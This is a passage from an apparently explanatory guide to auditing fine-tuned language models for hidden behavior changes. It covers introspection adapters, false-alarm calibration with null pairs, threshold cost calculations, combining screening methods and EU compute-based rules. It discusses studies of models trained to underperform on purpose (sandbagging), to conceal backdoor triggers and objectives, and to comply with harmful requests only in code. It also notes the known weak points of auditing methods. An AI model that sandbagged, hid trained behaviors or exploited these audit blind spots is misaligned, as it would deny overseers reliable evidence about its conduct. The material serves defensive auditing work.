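An introspection adapter is a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it learned in training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended Goel and colleagues' diff interpretation tuning to larger models and much more varied behaviors, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They also added a second stage to train the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.

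On AuditBench, an investigator with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their best tool, so the lead may be very small. The adapter also worked on nine models that complied with harmful requests only in code. An AI agent made five guesses from 100 of each model's answers, and one of the five was right 57.8% of the time. The adapter did this without the training data that Egler and colleagues' auditor relied on. On a rebuilt version of the model from Anthropic's 2025 game, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 trained habits, compared with two without it, but it never revealed the objective behind them.

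The adapter's main weakness is false positives. On models without a trained behavior, and especially on the original model, it tends to falsely report behaviors from its own training set, as Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge. They call the false-positive rate high but don't give a figure for these models.

The closest Shenoy and colleagues come to this is a test on Cedar and Oak, which underperform on purpose. With the adapter, these models claimed to do so in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that had other hidden behaviors, so one such answer has a likelihood ratio of only about 2. The details were usually wrong too, as the models tended to describe a password and a topic like those in the adapter's training set instead of their own behavior. Shenoy and colleagues had no benign fine-tunes of this Llama model as controls, and they accept that the adapter may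 have responded to some other feature that the underperforming models share.

Training the adapter on more harmless behavior may reduce false confessions, but it can also reduce correct ones. Some of the models in the training set played benign characters, such as a safety-minded medical expert. In one experiment, including them lowered the share of correct confessions on AuditBench's misaligned models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many examples of harmless behavior made the adapter less likely to report anything harmful. The adapter tested on Cedar and Oak was not trained on these benign characters, which may have raised its rate of false claims.

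*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) applied an introspection adapter to seven fine-tunes with a hidden behavior and one without, and found report rates from 0% to 100%. A single harmless control can show that false confessions occur, but not how often they occur across harmless fine-tunes. *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, a preliminary study, supplied the opening words of the original model's answer. Even a neutral opening led to a false confession, with or without the adapter.

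A true confession may also describe a behavior that predates the fine-tuning. Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on top of a model that already had a hidden behavior, and the model reported it in 8% to 10% of answers. When fine-tuning introduced the behavior after the adapter was trained, the rate was 22% to 26%. The retailer's auditor should therefore attach the adapter to both the original and the fine-tuned model and ask them the same questions. If both confess at similar rates to agreeing with false claims, the confession is either invented or describes a behavior that predates the fine-tuning. If only the fine-tuned model confesses, the auditor has a lead to check against harmless fine-tunes and the model's replies.

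## Setting thresholds in an audit

An auditor sets a threshold in five steps, all before seeing any results. The auditor names the behaviors that matter and the smallest change that matters for each, estimates the base rate and the harm a missed change or a false alarm would do, measures false alarms on null pairs, chooses the threshold, and decides how to word the verdict.

### Behaviors, costs and base rates

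The retailer's auditor could set a separate threshold for each behavior. With a single threshold for "something changed", the auditor would treat a chatbot that has become wordier the same as one that reveals other customers' addresses. The plan below is an example with invented figures.

| Behavior | Smallest change that matters | Cost ratio | Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed to flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
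| Wordier replies | 10 percentage points | 1 | 10% | 9 |
| Agreeing with false claims | 5 percentage points | 10 | 2% | 4.9 |
| Revealing other customers' data | 1 reply in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0 |

The last column follows from the decision rule that weighs the consequences of each kind of error. For customer data, the auditor should hold the model back on evidence that is even slightly more likely if the model changed than if it didn't, such as one odd reply that a tester can't explain. Equally weak evidence that wordiness changed doesn't justify a delay.

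An auditor who prefers a Bonferroni correction can still give the severe behaviors more of the 5% limit, for example 4% for customer data, 0.9% for false claims and 0.1% for wordiness.

### Three grades of null pair

Two identical copies of one model are the easiest null pair for a method to pass. Any difference between them comes from the measurement, including random sampling, the server and the judge. This noise can be large. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites Larsen's finding that a model switched between refusing and complying across sampling seeds and temperatures on about a quarter of prompts. Measuring this noise with identical copies helps the auditor decide how many answers to collect.

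A harder pair consists of two models fine-tuned on the same harmless data with different random seeds. Their weights and activations differ, so this pair can test methods for which identical copies give a difference of exactly zero. It also shows how much the results of training vary by chance. In *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a small Turkish language model, three training runs on identical data failed an identity test 3, 9 and 18 times in 50 trials. A standard significance test comparing 3 failures with 18 gives a p-value below 0.001. The two models do differ, but an auditor who attributed the difference to the training data would raise a false alarm. The developers concluded that two seeds were too few to tell a better recipe from luck, and began using three each time. Fraser and colleagues used five for each combination of model and dataset.

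The most demanding null pairs are varied harmless fine-tunes with about as many examples and training steps as the fine-tune under audit. Fraser and colleagues found that training for longer either increased a model's harmfulness or left it at an already raised level, so an auditor who calibrated on short fine-tunes could underestimate the false-alarm rate for long ones.

*CANARY* (2026), which looks for signs of harmful fine-tuning in a model's internal states, matched its controls similarly. The researchers fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice, on a harmless legal persona and on random tokens, at the same rates. The detector could not distinguish either control's signal from chance. When the researchers amplified the changes in the models' outputs, the models trained on harmful advice gave harmful answers to between 13.3% and 26.7% of prompts, and the controls gave none. But there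 were only 30 prompts, so the true rate for each control could be as high as about 10%. Neither control concerned medicine, so a model trained on sound medical advice, like the one Kaplan used, would have been a harder test.

| Null pair | Sources of difference | What it calibrates |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Sampling, servers, judge | Number of answers needed |
| Same harmless data, different seed | The above, plus chance in training | Whether the training data explains a difference |
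| Varied harmless fine-tunes of the same size | The above, plus harmless effects of the data | The false-alarm rate of the verdict |

The auditor should start with identical copies of the model because they are easy to make, and a method that raises alarms on them isn't worth testing further. But the auditor can set the final threshold only by testing the method on varied harmless fine-tunes.

The simplest way to set it is to score n harmless fine-tunes and flag only models that score higher than all of them. If the next harmless model comes from the same mix of jobs, it is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 models. Its chance of coming first, and so of causing a false alarm, is

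1 / (n + 1).

The false-alarm rate averages 1% with 99 harmless fine-tunes and 17% with five, the number in Egler and colleagues' trial. These are averages over the sets of fine-tunes the auditor might have collected, and an unlucky set can give a rate several times higher.

The auditor also has to audit the null pairs under the same conditions as the real model. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tested AI models that check solutions for errors, with and without an earlier episode of audit and repair in their context. In one comparison, the earlier episode lowered three models' false-alarm rates by 2.8, 3.5 and 6.5 percentage points, and their detection rates by 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 points. The models became more lenient without becoming detectably better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. The leniency helped in that experiment,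 because most of the original false alarms were about errors the models had made up. But if an auditor calibrates an AI judge in fresh conversations and then uses it at the end of a long investigation, its error rates may differ from those measured during calibration.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a fine-tuning provider handles 100,000 jobs, 100 of them harmful, and refuses every job that Egler and colleagues' auditing agent flags. The results below use the published rates for the agent with all its tools.

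| False-alarm rate | Harmful jobs caught | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 0 | |
| 1% | 56 | 999 | 20 |
| 5% | 60 | 4,995 | 1,025 |

Raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% adds about 4 catches and 3,996 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if missing a harmful job is over 1,000 times as bad as refusing an honest one. The overall average at the 5% rate is much lower, at 83 false alarms per catch, because nearly all the catches were already made at the 1% rate, with 999 false alarms. A provider that relied on this average might wrongly accept the 5% rate when a miss is only 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

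The scores between the two thresholds contain almost no information about harm. Scores in this range occurred in 3.9% of audits of harmful models and 4% of audits of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1. The provider would do about as well by keeping the stricter threshold and refusing another 4% of jobs at random.

The number of extra false alarms per extra catch is

(rise in false-alarm rate / rise in detection rate) × (1 − p) / p,

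where p is the base rate. If 10% of the jobs are harmful, moving from 1% to 5% adds 390 catches and 3,600 false alarms, or about 9 alarms per catch. The table shows the cost ratio at which each move begins to pay.

| Base rate | From 0% to 1% false alarms | From 1% to 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 1,025 |
| 1% | 2 | 102 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 9 |

The provider often needs only a rough idea of how much worse a missed attack is than a refusal. At a base rate of 0.1%, the 1% threshold causes the least expected harm of the three if a missed attack is between 20 and about 1,000 times as bad as a refusal. The provider does need a reasonable estimate of the base rate, because a tenfold error in it shifts both ends of that range about tenfold.

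A provider should not avoid this calculation by flagging a fixed share of jobs, such as the riskiest 1%. Like Kumar's percentile cut-off, a fixed share limits how many harmful jobs the audit can catch. If 10% of jobs were harmful, flagging 1% would miss nine out of ten harmful jobs even if the ranking were perfect.

### When the false-alarm rate is uncertain

These calculations treat the 1% false-alarm rate as exact. Even if an auditor raised no alarms in 100 independent audits of harmless models, the true rate could be close to 3%. The provider could therefore see anywhere from no false alarms to about 3,000.

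Repeated audits of the same few models leave more uncertainty. If the auditor examines each model m times, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same model, the effective number of independent audits is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If five harmless models are each audited 20 times, and the correlation between results on the same model is 0.5, the 100 audits give about as much information as 10 independent ones. Zero alarms would then be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 27%. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 different harmless models with no alarms.

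A provider can estimate its false-alarm rate from its own customers' fine-tuning jobs. If only one job in 1,000 is harmful, nearly all flags are false alarms, so the share of jobs flagged is almost equal to the false-alarm rate. A provider that flags 250 of its first 10,000 jobs has a rate of about 2.5%, whatever the published figure, and can raise its threshold if that is too high. It can't measure its detection rate this way, because nobody sees the attacks it missed, so it needs model organisms for that.

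### Combining methods

Suppose two methods each have a 60% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent. If the audit flags a model when either method does, it misses a changed model only when both methods miss it, so its detection rate is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. Its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If both methods have to flag the model, the detection rate is 0.6², or 36%, and the false-alarm rate is 0.05², or 0.25%.

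If the provider with 100 harmful jobs among 100,000 accepts a flag from either method instead of requiring both, it catches 48 more harmful jobs but also gets about 9,500 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing a harmful job is more than about 200 times as bad as a false alarm.

Errors are rarely independent. The table shows what happens if the two methods' results have a correlation of 0.3 for both changed and unchanged models.

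| Rule | Detection, independent | False alarms, independent | Detection, correlated | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method alone | 60% | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| Either may flag | 84% | 9.75% | 77% | 8.3% |
| Both must flag | 36% | 0.25% | 43% | 1.7% |

Requiring both methods to agree now gives nearly seven times as many false alarms as it would if the methods were independent. If they were perfectly correlated, both rules would give 60% and 5%, so the second method would add nothing.

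Two methods tend to raise false alarms together when both react to the same harmless oddity. For example, a retailer's chatbot that puts the company's slogan in every reply could look suspicious in its weights, activations and answers. Methods also tend to miss the same changes if they depend on the same inputs, such as prompts that never contain the trigger. Combining methods that use different evidence therefore helps. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' whale models, analyzing the weights and analyzing the output probabilities each found a change that the other missed.

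The auditor can measure the correlation by running both methods on the same null pairs and counting how often both raise an alarm. Confirming a joint rate as low as 0.25% would take about 1,200 null pairs with no joint alarms. Few auditors have that many, so they should treat 0.25% as the best case.

If the methods are independent, the auditor can also multiply their likelihood ratios. A flag from one of these methods has a ratio of 12, and a clean result has a ratio of 0.42. Two flags give 144, and one flag with one clean result gives about 5. An auditor who needs a ratio of 20 should require both flags, while one who needs only 4 should act on a single flag. If one method is much better than the other, multiplying gives its result more weight, while a simple vote counts both results equally.

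### A sensitive screen, then a check

Running every method on every model takes a lot of compute. An auditor can instead screen all the models with a sensitive method that needs little compute, then examine only the flagged ones more closely.

Suppose the screen catches 90% of harmful jobs and flags 20% of honest ones, and the closer check confirms 80% of the harmful jobs it receives and 1% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 jobs, 100 of them harmful, the screen passes on 90 harmful jobs and 19,980 honest ones. The check confirms 72 of the harmful jobs and about 200 of the honest ones. The auditing agent alone, at a 1% false-alarm rate, would catch 56 harmful jobs and raise 999 false alarms.

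The two stages need different thresholds because their false alarms have different costs. Suppose a check costs $20, catches 80% of harmful jobs, and wrongly refuses 1% of honest ones. Each wrongful refusal costs $500, and each missed attack costs $10,000. Checking an honest job then costs about $25 on average, and checking a harmful job saves about $8,000. A check is therefore worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds about 25 / 8,000, or 0.3%. Refusing a job without a check is worthwhile only above 500 / 10,500, or 4.8%.

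The check can remove the screen's false alarms but can't catch the ten harmful jobs the screen missed. A provider that wants to catch more than 90% of harmful jobs has to lower the screen's threshold and run more checks.

If the screen uses a dictionary of latents, the check should test whether the model uses the latents the screen found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of a latent for "confessing previous faults" that appears only in the fine-tuned model. Finding this latent doesn't establish that it causes the model to confess anything, or that the original model couldn't confess. The latent may also represent an existing concept whose direction fine-tuning has rotated, which current dictionary methods can't distinguish from a new concept.

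Kassem and colleagues add the latent's direction to the fine-tuned model's activations and, separately, subtract it, which is a better test than only adding it. If adding the direction produces the behavior, the model can respond to that direction. If subtracting it removes the behavior from otherwise normal replies, that is stronger evidence that the model was relying on the direction. The auditor should also subtract a random direction of the same length, because a large enough disturbance can disrupt any behavior.

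If the screen flags agreement with false claims, the retailer's auditor may need only a behavioral check that counts how often each model agrees with new false claims.

The auditor has to measure the check's false-alarm rate on harmless models that the screen flagged, not on typical harmless models. The flagged models are often unusual in ways that may also cause a false alarm in the check. If the check wrongly confirmed 10% of them instead of 1%, the provider would refuse about 2,000 harmless jobs instead of 200.

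Severity also affects which flags an auditor should check and whether the release should wait. The retailer's auditor might investigate every sign that the chatbot reveals customer data, and keep the model offline until the check is complete. For wordiness, the auditor might check only the strongest signs and let the release go ahead in the meantime.

### The "not determined" verdict

Sometimes the evidence supports neither verdict. Taylor and colleagues' auditing team, for example, ended up giving the same probability to Oak, which underperformed on purpose, and to Maple, which was harmless. An auditor in this position should be able to report "not determined".

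An auditor who has measured a change can compare its confidence interval with the smallest change that matters. If that threshold is five percentage points, the auditor reports an important change when the whole interval lies above five, no important change when it all lies below five, and "not determined" when it includes five. The retailer's first analysis of 400 messages gave an interval from −1.6 to 5.6 points, so its result is "not determined".

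A failed search for a trigger is often inconclusive. If the weights show signs of a backdoor but the auditor can't find an input that activates it, normal replies to ordinary prompts are weak evidence that the model is safe.

Whether to continue testing depends on how the cost of the test compares with the expected cost of deciding now. Suppose a false alarm costs $1,000, a missed change costs $50,000, and the auditor puts the probability of an important change at 3%. Clearing the model has an expected cost of $1,500, and flagging it has an expected cost of $970. Flagging is cheaper, and a perfect test would remove its expected cost, so the test would be worth up to $970. If the perfect test cost $300, the auditor should use it only when the probability is between 0.6% and 70%. Real tests make mistakes and are worth less, so the range is narrower for a real test at the same price.

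The auditor and the developer should agree in advance on what happens after an undetermined verdict. Otherwise, a developer with a release date to meet is likely to treat that verdict as clearance. The retailer might hold back the chatbot if the question concerns customer data, and release it with extra monitoring if it concerns wordiness. Trials of auditing methods should also report how often the verdict was "not determined", because an auditor who always gives that answer would have no missed changes or false alarms counted against them.

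### Reporting what the audit could have found

A statement that nothing important changed is useful only if readers know what size of change the audit would have detected. *CleanScore* (2026), which checks whether models have an unfair advantage on the published versions of benchmark questions, is a good example of how to report this. It planted advantages of different sizes in simulated audits, 4,000 per setting, and reported the detection rate for each size.

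The retailer's auditor could do the same for the 400 false claims. This table assumes that the before model agrees with 10% of them and that the significance test is an ordinary one at the 5% level. The last column also assumes that 2% of the claims are ones only the before model agrees with, as in the earlier paired example.

| True rise in agreement | Detection rate, answers treated as unrelated | Detection rate, answers paired by question |
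|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 15% | 37% |
| 5 points | 57% | 92% |
| 7 points | 83% | 99% |
| 10 points | 98% | Over 99% |

The smallest rise that matters to the retailer is five points. Using the same 400 messages, the audit would miss a rise of that size more than 40% of the time without pairing and about 8% of the time with it.

A formula can't give these figures for a more complicated audit, such as one by an AI agent. The auditor can instead fine-tune copies of the model to have the behavior at different strengths, mix them with harmless fine-tunes, and run the whole audit without telling the agent which is which. Each strength needs several training seeds. *CleanScore* repeated four of its planted cases with three more seeds each, but the interval around one of its main estimates did not narrow.

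The report's wording should be as specific as the test. The retailer's auditor could report that any rise in agreement with false claims is below five points on messages like the 400 tested, with reasoning off. The report should also state how likely the audit was to detect a five-point rise and that nobody searched for triggers.

### Legal triggers based on computing power

Some rules base the threshold on the amount of training instead of the model's behavior. The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models certain duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's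 indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed one instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model counts as posing systemic risk and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding, but they reflect how the Commission interprets the law. According to the guidelines, the Commission's power to enforce these duties, including with fines, began on August 2, 2026.

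Training computation is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training data. If the retailer's original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, full fine-tuning would need more than 5 trillion to reach the threshold. A fine-tune on 10 million tokens of customer conversations is 500,000 times too small.

As a detector of important changes, this test would have a false-alarm rate and a detection rate both close to zero. Egler and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning a model on ten examples that gave it a new identity made it answer arbitrary harmful questions. A company could cause a false alarm by using a huge amount of computation on a change that hardly affects behavior, but the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

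The European Commission deliberately chose a high threshold. Its *General FAQ* explains that companies become providers through fine-tuning only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without excessive burden. The test also takes little effort to apply, and a company can apply it before training. It determines who has to document a model, not whether the model is safe to release. A retailer that assumed nothing important had changed because its model fell below the threshold would miss almost every change discussed here.

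The rule also treats the original developer differently. The Commission regards a developer's model as the same model however much the developer trains it after the first large training run. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer still has to assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life.

A regulator could measure changes in behavior directly instead of relying on training computation. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They regard computation as a proxy that needs testing, because some training methods change a model much more than others for the same amount of computation, and because removing a skill is much easier than adding one. To test whether computation predicts changes in behavior, they suggest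 applying each common method at various strengths to several models and measuring how much the models' capabilities change. They set no threshold because they consider that a policy choice.

The measure Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer would still miss many of the changes that matter in an audit. It scores both models in four cognitive domains and adds up the absolute differences. A shift of one point in every domain totals 4, so it counts as larger than a shift of three points in a single domain. Using the largest single difference would reverse the order. They chose the sum because they want to know whether a model has changed broadly, and they accept that it will overlook improvements on a few specific tasks. They also note that a model's propensities can change while its capabilities stay the same, but leave measuring propensities to future work. For example, the retailer's chatbot could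 get the same capability scores before and after fine-tuning even if it had started to agree that the warranty covers water damage.
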